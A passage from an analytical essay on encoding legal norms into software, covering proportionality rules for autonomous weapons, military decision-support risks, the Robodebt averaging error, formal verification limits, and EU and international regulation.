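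Suppose one reasonable commander would accept a ratio of up to 0.4 and another up to 0.6. At a ratio of 0.5, the first would refuse to attack and the second would go ahead, and both would be acting lawfully. If the encoder sets p at 0.4, the program classifies the second commander's lawful decision as unlawful. If she sets it at 0.6, the program has the outer limit of the law right, but a machine that attacks whenever p permits will carry out every attack up to that limit, causing more harm than human commanders whose limits are spread across the range. She could instead use two thresholds and refer anything between 0.4 and 0.6 to a person. This represents the disagreement better, although she would still need a source for both thresholds.

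### Can anyone compare lives with military advantage?

Dividing harm by advantage assumes a fixed rate of exchange between them, as METHAD's weighted sum did for autonomy and welfare. Commanders can seldom estimate how many people an attack will save, though they can often estimate how many it will kill.

Zając discusses a rare case in which the comparison is fairly direct. An American captain, under fire with two wounded men, fired missiles at a building although he knew a mother and child were inside. He had first tried other ways to get the occupants out. If the two soldiers would otherwise have died, he exchanged two lives for two. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must value the lives of its own soldiers and those of enemy civilians roughly equally. On this view, the captain's attack was acceptable, but it would not have been if two mothers and four children had been inside.

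Hurka's rule covers only lives, but most attacks gain ground or destroy equipment, and civilian harm includes injuries and the loss of homes and water supplies. Zając remarks that we would doubt the sanity of someone who thought it acceptable to save a life by making seven families homeless, but not eight families. A program with a single threshold gives this sort of answer at every boundary.

Coarser categories make the boundaries less absurd. J. D. Wright sorts both harm and advantage into marginal, moderate and substantial, which gives a table with nine cells. Substantial harm for a marginal advantage is clearly excessive. Harm and advantage in the same category count as proportionate, although Wright advises against such attacks in counterinsurgency. Zając objects that people will now argue about "moderate" instead of "excessive". They will, but two officers can at least use the table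 to find out whether they disagree about the harm or the advantage.

An encoder could also do without a common scale by reasoning from agreed cases, as the result model of precedent does. Zając expects reasonable people to agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is excessive in nearly all scenarios, and that killing one is usually not. Other cases follow if people can rank harms against harms and advantages against advantages:

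| Expected civilian deaths | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | One tank | Excessive, since the harm is greater than in the first agreed case |
| 100 | One supply truck | Excessive, if a truck is worth less than a tank |
| 1 | Two tanks | Not excessive, since the advantage is greater than in the second agreed case |
| 20 | One tank | Open |

The program does not need to measure lives and tanks on a common scale, and it can report that it has no answer. But the open region is very large, and only more agreed cases would shrink it. Zając doubts that military lawyers and ethicists could currently supply a good enough collection of solved cases. Each case must also include its circumstances, since one death is harder to justify if the tank's crew is about to surrender.

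### Moving the judgment to an earlier time

Zając accepts that software below human-level intelligence can't judge whether harm is excessive. He therefore proposes three ways to use autonomous weapons without having them make that judgment:

```
z1:  PERMITTED  IF  expected_harm(a) is negligible

z2:  PERMITTED  IF  expected_harm(a) <= limit(target)
                AND  now < expiry(target)

z3:  PERMITTED  IF  expected_harm(a) <= limit(target_type, sector)
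                AND  now < expiry(target_type, sector)
```

Rule z1 confines the weapon to places without civilians, such as some deserts and much of the sea and air. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso objects that limits this strict would make autonomous weapons pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that the weapons would still be useful in naval and air combat, which interest military planners most, and that a person could take control of the same aircraft for other missions. The encoded rule should require positive evidence that no civilians are present, not just a failure to detect them.

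Under z2, a commander decides the most harm that a particular target would justify and how long that limit remains valid. A railway line will probably matter as much tomorrow as today, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. The machine only estimates the harm and compares it with the limit. Zając sees this as an advantage over human pilots, who may lower the estimate if they want a strike to go ahead.

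But Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel an attack that becomes disproportionate, which can happen because the advantage has fallen. A machine that re-estimates only the harm won't detect that the defenders have left the building. Zając answers that human pilots who lose contact with their commanders also act on outdated instructions. They do, but a pilot who sees the defenders leave can conclude that the advantage has fallen. The encoder could partly fix this by making the permission conditional on the facts that the advantage depends on, such as `defenders_present`.

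Rule z3 extends the idea to types of target. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths could be justified by destroying a particular type of target, such as a tank, in a given sector. Zając calls this a "price tag". The limit would reflect only the general value of weakening the enemy's forces, and the program would count any further tactical advantage as zero. The program would therefore be more restrictive than a well-informed officer, except when it mistakes an abandoned tank for a working one. Zając says commanders must allow for such errors, which they could do by lowering the limit.

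This proposal has attracted the strongest objections. Markus Wagner writes that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Zając replies that this can't be true however short the interval, or nobody could lawfully fire artillery or a torpedo, which take time to arrive. Louise Doswald-Beck holds that nobody can say that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can justify a figure such as 241, but says that people can identify some numbers as clearly excessive and lower ones as clearly acceptable. If they couldn't, human commanders couldn't apply the proportionality rule either. This reply supports a price tag only if the number is clearly acceptable, and z3 doesn't ensure that commanders choose such a number.

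A harder problem is that the harm allowed in separate attacks adds up. If the program allows up to two civilian deaths for each tank and the machines destroy 50 tanks in an offensive, they may kill 100 civilians without ever exceeding the limit. The ICRC's commentary requires people to judge a coordinated attack in many places as a whole. The program would therefore have to keep a running total of harm across all the machines. It would also have to adjust the value of each further tank, because destroying the fiftieth may matter much less than destroying the first.

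Zając compares price tags to the formulas that experts drew up for distributing COVID vaccines, which few people would want to replace with a local doctor's intuition. The comparison is a good argument for consistency, but a vaccine formula distributes a benefit, and the people it affects can read it and object. An army is unlikely to publish its price tags, and the people who bear the risk usually live on the enemy's side.

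### Learned values and uncertain outcomes

Zurek and colleagues suggest another source for the numbers. People would score many possible results of attacks for military advantage and civilian welfare, and a machine-learning model would learn to predict the scores. The program could then account for differences that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel.

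A model trained this way reproduces its annotators' opinions and, like METHAD's single labels, hides their disagreements. Officers and the residents of a bombed city might give very different scores. Zurek and colleagues call evaluating the results the key technical and moral challenge of their approach. They also ask, but do not answer, whether human labels amount to human control over the resulting decisions.

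The results of an attack are also uncertain, so the framework averages scores, weighted by probability. The outcome can depend on whether it averages harm or the inverse of harm. Suppose one attack with an advantage of 8 has an even chance of causing a harm of 1 or 9, while another with the same advantage is certain to cause a harm of 5. Both have an expected harm of 5, and with p at 0.5 both fail the workshop test, since 5 ÷ 8 is about 0.63. If civilian value is instead scored as 1 divided by harm, the certain attack gets 0.2, but the uncertain attack gets an average of about 0.56, as if its harm were only 1.8. Under the corrected journal test, the uncertain attack scores 4.4 and passes, while the certain attack scores 1.6 and fails. Averaging the harm before inverting it would remove this bias towards uncertain attacks.

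The framework also leaves out results too improbable to count as a reasonable chance. With a cut-off of 1%, it would exclude a 0.5% chance of hitting a chemical store and killing 2,000 people, although this alone adds ten expected deaths. The outcome can also depend on how finely the program divides its predictions. If it lists 200 casualty figures with a probability of 0.5% each, all fall below the cut-off. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) examines how to combine uncertainty with the evaluation of harm and advantage. The treaty's words "expected" and "anticipated" require a forecast, but they don't settle whether a small risk of a massacre should be weighted by its expected deaths or more heavily.

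### Commanders who work with numbers

Numbers also influence people who make the final decision themselves. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) criticises decision-support systems for extending a long trend towards quantifying legal judgments. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some allies have used. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below the cut-off, a commander may authorise the strike without asking a superior.

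As a rule about who decides, this is unobjectionable. The danger comes from reading it as a rule about what is lawful:

```
intended:   expected_deaths(a) > n    =>  OBLIGATORY: refer a to a superior
misread:    expected_deaths(a) <= n   =>  PERMITTED: launch a
```

The second rule doesn't follow from the first. An attack that kills three civilians for a trivial gain is disproportionate whether the cut-off is zero or thirty. But a busy headquarters can easily go from applying the first rule to applying the second. Dorsey cites a 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* in which an Israeli operator said that, without special permission, the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, with 20 civilian deaths as collateral damage. If the account is accurate, the army was largely applying a number instead of judging whether each attack was proportionate.

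Dorsey also describes several effects on the commander's thinking. Automation bias leads people to trust a system's output too much, and the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) warns that someone might launch an attack based on that output without assessing whether the attack is lawful. Anchoring pulls later judgments towards an early casualty estimate, even when new information suggests a different figure. Officers who repeatedly follow recommendations may lose the ability to make the assessment themselves. In a longer article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey warns that over-reliance on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal.

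These risks are plausible, but human staff have long given commanders casualty estimates, which can also anchor their judgment. Experiments with trained officers could test how much worse software makes the effect. As a precaution, before seeing the estimate, the commander could write down the advantage and the most harm it could justify. This resembles Zając's z2 with a person in place of the machine, and it protects the judgment of excessiveness but not the estimate itself.

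Maathuis takes a more favourable view in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*. Her model simulates how decision-makers, the environment and operational factors interact, and she argues that AI could make proportionality decisions more transparent, more consistent and less subjective. But consistency helps little if the shared standard is wrong, since the reversed formula is also consistent.

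Some critics base their argument on the weaknesses of existing systems. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision-support systems on legal assessments* (2023) reports Taylor Woodcock's conclusion that such systems could not yet make the contextual and qualitative judgments that proportionality requires. Better models could make that argument obsolete, but Dorsey's would still apply because people are likely to question a system less as it improves.

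### Do the tools change the law?

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that the use of AI changes the law of targeting itself. The rules leave commanders a wide margin of appreciation, whereas software needs precise parameters. He expects the law to become more objective as armed forces convert the rules into such parameters. Vestner goes further than Geairon, who holds that only the application of the rules changes.

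Each army can choose its own value of p for its software, and that value has no legal force. But the software could still influence the law, because the legal standard depends on what a reasonable commander would do. If all well-trained officers use a system that recommends attacks up to a ratio of 0.6, a court may come to regard 0.6 as what a reasonable commander would accept. The software could also make the law stricter, because an officer who ignored its warning about a nearby hospital would look unreasonable.

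Changes of this kind predate AI. In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Gunneflo and Noll (2023) treat legal commentaries on proportionality as an older, analogue form of decision support. They argue that proportionality has grown from a space for discretion within particular rules into a master norm that is "remaking rules by stealth".

States could instead change the standard openly. Zając quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli's suggestion that autonomous weapons might oblige states to agree on how to calculate proportionality. Such an agreement would have an authority that a programmer's default value lacks. But it would probably change the existing rule as well as clarify it. According to Zając, the drafters prohibited "excessive" harm without specifying a ratio because they knew that nobody could weigh civilian harm against military advantage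 exactly.

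## Deciding which decisions to leave to the rules

Any institution that encodes norms has to decide what to leave to the program, as Zając does when he divides the proportionality judgment between software and officers. Five questions help, and it makes sense to ask them in this order:

1. Is the norm settled? If lawyers or ethicists disagree about what it requires, a program that decides cases also takes a side in their dispute.
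2. Can the program reliably observe whether the predicates hold?
3. Can anyone reverse a wrong decision before it does lasting harm?
4. Can the person affected contest the decision?
5. Who answers for it?

Appeals and accountability can limit the damage from occasional mistakes, but they aren't enough when a program applies a disputed norm or relies on facts it can't observe, because it may then be wrong in a large share of cases. Whether a decision is suitable for automation can also depend on its outcome, so an institution may automate granting claims but not refusing them.

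### A simple rule that was not the law

In 2015, the Australian government began using tax records to find people it had overpaid in benefits, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The law based entitlement on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a total for the year. The program therefore divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the income for every fortnight.

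Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose the full benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above 100 dollars.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | 0 | 1,000 |
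| Benefit due per fortnight | 550 | 100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | 550 | 550 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | 0 | 5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the program calculates a debt of 5,850 dollars. It executed its rule correctly and would treat everyone with her tax record the same way, but the rule differed from the law. The statute's predicate was fortnightly income, and the encoders replaced it with a figure that was easier to obtain. The two are sure to match only for people whose income never changes, which is rare among people who move on and off benefits.

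The government then left recipients to disprove the debts, often with payslips from years before. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the government used averaging to claim about $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal Cabinet approved did not mention this advice. Its 57 recommendations include explaining automated decisions to the public in plain language, opening the rules and algorithms to independent experts, and giving a body the power to audit them.

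*Law at the Speed of AI* cites Robodebt as automated decision-making that caused harm at scale without adequate legal control. The tribunal that reviews benefit decisions provided some control. From 2017, its members found in individual cases that averaging income did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed these decisions nor changed the program, and it gave up the rule only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Until then, people could successfully challenge their own debts, but the department kept using the same rule to raise debts against others.

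### What an institution can certify beforehand

Before a program makes any decisions, software can check whether a finite set of rules is consistent and whether it produces a conclusion in every possible case (coverage).

The hospital code with three rules, c1 to c3, on missing consent, emergencies and advance refusals, is small enough to check by hand. The rules use four yes-or-no predicates, which gives 16 combinations. Four are impossible, because a patient who is unable to consent has not consented, so 12 remain.

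The priorities resolve every conflict among the 12, and the check would show if the encoder had left out a priority. The check also finds two gaps in the original code. No rule covers a patient who has consented and has no advance refusal, whether or not it is an emergency. Under the safer default, which requires an explicit permission, the program would block treatment for patients who had agreed to it.

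Two other cases pass the check even though the result is wrong. A competent patient who refused a transfusion in writing years ago may consent to one today. Unless the encoder makes her consent cancel the earlier refusal, the third rule still forbids the transfusion. The program reaches exactly one conclusion, so it passes both checks. The averaging rule would also have passed, because it produces exactly one debt for every tax record. Only tests on decided cases would reveal either mistake.

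Larger codes need a solver, because thirty yes-or-no predicates give more than a billion combinations. A solver can often answer the question without listing them all. For numbers such as income, usually only the thresholds in the rules matter, so values between the same two thresholds can be treated as one case.

Certifying arbitrary programs has a theoretical limit. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no machine can always recognise the right choice, even with all the relevant information. In their thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch and hands over its source code. A robot must release her if the software is safe, and keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working.

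The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The argument of Englert and colleagues then takes three steps:

1. Take any program B and any input for it.
2. Write switch software that receives a string of n characters, simulates the first n steps of B, and misdirects the train if B has stopped by then.
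3. This software misdirects a train on some input exactly if B eventually stops. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The switch software always finishes quickly, so banning slow programs would not help the robot. Englert and colleagues apply the result to war by imagining drones that inspect the autopilots of suspicious vehicles and must attack any vehicle whose autopilot contains malicious code.

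The theorem is sound, but it is narrower than the phrase "limitations to machine ethics" suggests. It shows that no single checker can be right about every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that particular programs are safe. Englert and colleagues concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial, and they don't claim to know whether a human inspector would do better. The ethical question in their example is also trivial, since everyone agrees that the train should not hit the workers. The robot fails because it can't predict what the software will do.

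A buyer can avoid the problem by refusing software that comes without a proof. Englert and colleagues recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine even where finding one is hard. Englert and colleagues also worry that a government might excuse a war crime as a "provably" unavoidable malfunction. That would be a poor excuse, because nobody forced the government to deploy a program without a proof. But a proof shows only that the software meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. For example, an engineer could easily have proved that the Robodebt program divided by 26, as specified.

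### Four decisions compared

| | Benefit claim | Genomic data request | Refusal of treatment | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the norm settled? | Mostly | Yes, if the consent fits the standard terms | Yes, for competent adults | Distinction largely, proportionality much less |
| Can the program observe the predicates? | Yes, with fortnightly pay data | The tags, but not the researcher's real purpose | Often not capacity | Some objects, but rarely what people are doing |
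| Can anyone reverse an error? | Usually, if they find it soon | A wrong refusal, but not a wrong release | Often not | No |
| Can the person affected contest it? | Yes, if she sees the calculation | The researcher can, but participants seldom know | Yes, while she can communicate | Not in advance |
| Who answers for it? | The department | The data access committee | The treating doctor | The commander and the state |

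A department could pay benefits automatically wherever employers report wages by the fortnight. It should be slower to automate debts, because a mistake costs the claimant money and the claimant may not notice it. If 2% of 100,000 automatic debts are wrong and one in ten of the people affected objects, the department hears about 200 errors, while 1,800 people may pay money they don't owe. So a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the program works. A person should check each debt against the claimant's actual fortnightly wages before the department sends the letter.

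With genomic data, wrongly approving a request is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. A researcher whose request the software wrongly rejects can ask the committee to look again, but nobody can recall data that a drug company has already copied. The participant probably never learns of the release. The software's decisions nearly always matched those of human committees, which supports automatic approval for datasets with the broadest consent. For narrow or unusual consents, the software could reject obvious mismatches and pass everything else to the committee.

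The norm on refusing treatment is clear, but a patient's capacity to refuse is hard to observe. When the record contains a refusal, hospital software can safely put a planned operation on hold and call a doctor. It should not set the refusal aside, because that requires a finding of incapacity, and a system that judges several abilities separately can easily find incapacity where there is none. In an emergency, the clinician at the bedside must be able to override a hold at once and record why.

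The decision to attack is the least suitable to leave to rules on nearly every question. Reasonable commanders can reach different judgments about proportionality, and those killed can't appeal or be helped by a later investigation. Software may still block an attack or warn against it. The answers change for a warship's defences against incoming missiles. A missile is plainly a military objective, sensors can track its speed and course, and there may be no civilians nearby at sea. The crew may also have only seconds to respond. Letting the machine fire is easier to justify in this case, provided that it can distinguish a missile from an airliner.

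### Legal limits on civilian decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws that contain suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

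An institution might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program suggests. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court added in a 2025 case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet that a person being scored can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data.

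These rights would have helped someone with a false debt, because an explanation would have revealed the averaging. They would not have stopped the scheme by themselves, because Article 22 regulates how an institution reaches a decision, and a government can meet the article's requirements while using a rule that misstates benefit law.

The EU's AI Act goes further for the uses it classes as high-risk, which include deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Providers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules defined by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a simple program that divides by 26. It may cover a logic program that derives conclusions from encoded knowledge,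 although such a program is much easier to inspect than a trained network. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

In its October 2025 position on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine process. The ICRC points out that an autonomous weapon reacts to a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. That person must therefore assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make throughout the period and area of its operation.

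This resembles a coverage check in which the commander has to go through the cases. She can do that for a fixed gun that fires at missiles for an hour, but hardly for a drone that searches a city for a week. The ICRC therefore asks for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operations. It would also allow these weapons only where there are no civilians, and only under human supervision. It wants to ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict or explain, and weapons that target people. Its practical reason for the second ban is that a person's protection can change quickly before the strike, for instance when he surrenders.

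According to the paper, much of present practice is already close to these limits. Most autonomous weapons operate where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises nearly all of them. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening these constraints. The paper's proposals do not cover software that only influences commanders' decisions, for example by estimating casualties or recommending targets.

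States have not agreed to make such limits binding, though they have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that operates by consensus. In September 2026, Le Poidevin reported that opposition from the US and Russia had put agreement in doubt (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Before the treaty's review conference, experts from the member states agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left the instrument's legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

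The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating such rules, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations to start in 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

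According to the same report, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call a month earlier to negotiate an instrument. Those states could draft a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out. For now, anyone who encodes targeting rules has to work with existing IHL.

### Would a better machine still need a human?

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that tests show autonomous weapons apply a norm with fewer errors than the people they would replace, but still want a person to be able to intervene in each targeting decision. Their main reason is that international humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. They recall George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which he had an enemy soldier in his sights and chose not to take a shot the law allowed,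 partly because the man was running along holding up his trousers.

An encoding of the principle of distinction outputs PERMITTED, but a machine needs something more to make it attack. If the designer adds the rule "attack whenever permitted", which no treaty contains, she turns every permission in the treaty into an order. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies would then always use all the force the law allows. They also connect the loss of choice with human dignity, since soldiers on both sides would lose the sense that someone might still decide not to attack.

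The argument about permissions is strong, but a designer can partly answer it. She could require a specific order for each attack, as Arkin's governor does, or forbid attacks on soldiers who pose no threat and could be captured. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine with built-in restraint would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also accept that a machine might reduce suffering enough to outweigh the value of human choice. The appeal to dignity is harder to assess. The freedom that lets a soldier spare someone unexpectedly also lets him kill someone unexpectedly, and civilians may care more about how often each happens than about the soldier's freedom to choose.

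Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. He cites a study in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They paid too little attention to how common real threats were and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

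Heller also doubts that supervision helps. Besides automation bias, he describes the opposite problem of trusting a system too little. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring their own system's information that the aircraft was climbing. He adds that an operator can't concentrate for hours on a screen where little happens, or keep track of a swarm. He replies to the dignity objection that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet doesn't see its victims as individuals either.

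His alternative is "meaningful human certification". Before activating a weapon, people would choose lawful targets or types of target and confirm that the machine can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would do this calmly, before the fighting starts, when they are less prone to bias.

The psychological evidence is a good reason to distrust a rule that merely puts a person in front of a screen. It doesn't show that a machine would do better, and Heller's claim that machines will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers is a forecast. Robodebt also counts against relying on calm decisions made in advance. Officials had time and legal advice when they designed the averaging rule, and the program repeated their mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Mistakes by individual soldiers or clerks vary more, so colleagues have a better chance of noticing them. Certified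 systems would need regular checks while in use, and someone would need the power to withdraw certification.

Two legal theorists defend human involvement because it lets people contest decisions. Mireille Hildebrandt argues in *Code-driven Law* (2020) that legal protection depends on written rules that can be interpreted in more than one way, so that a person can argue for a different reading in court, whereas code fixes one reading in advance. Laurence Diver argues in *Digisprudence* (2021) that a written rule leaves a gap between the text and its enforcement, in which people can question the rule or decline to follow it, while code can interpret and enforce a rule at the same moment.

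Human decisions can be just as hard to contest. An official may reject a claim because she dislikes the applicant's accent and then record a neutral reason, whereas anyone with access to an encoded rule can see which facts it uses. Access isn't enough, though. Someone with a false debt needs to argue that the rule misstates the law, and the program can't assess that argument. She needs a person who can cancel her debt and change the rule for everyone else.

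For a benefit claim, it is usually enough for a person to become involved after the program decides, as long as nobody collects the money first. The target of an attack can't argue afterwards, so the case for a human decision beforehand is much stronger there, even if the machine has the lower error rate. But if the machine would save a great many civilians, insisting on human approval for each attack would be hard to justify to them.

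Whoever is held responsible for a decision also needs some control over it. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts that a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Companies and armies can't shift responsibility to software, but they can shift it to someone junior. An officer given ten seconds to approve each target can sign for the attack, but she probably couldn't explain afterwards why it was lawful. The people who set that time limit would bear more responsibility than she does.
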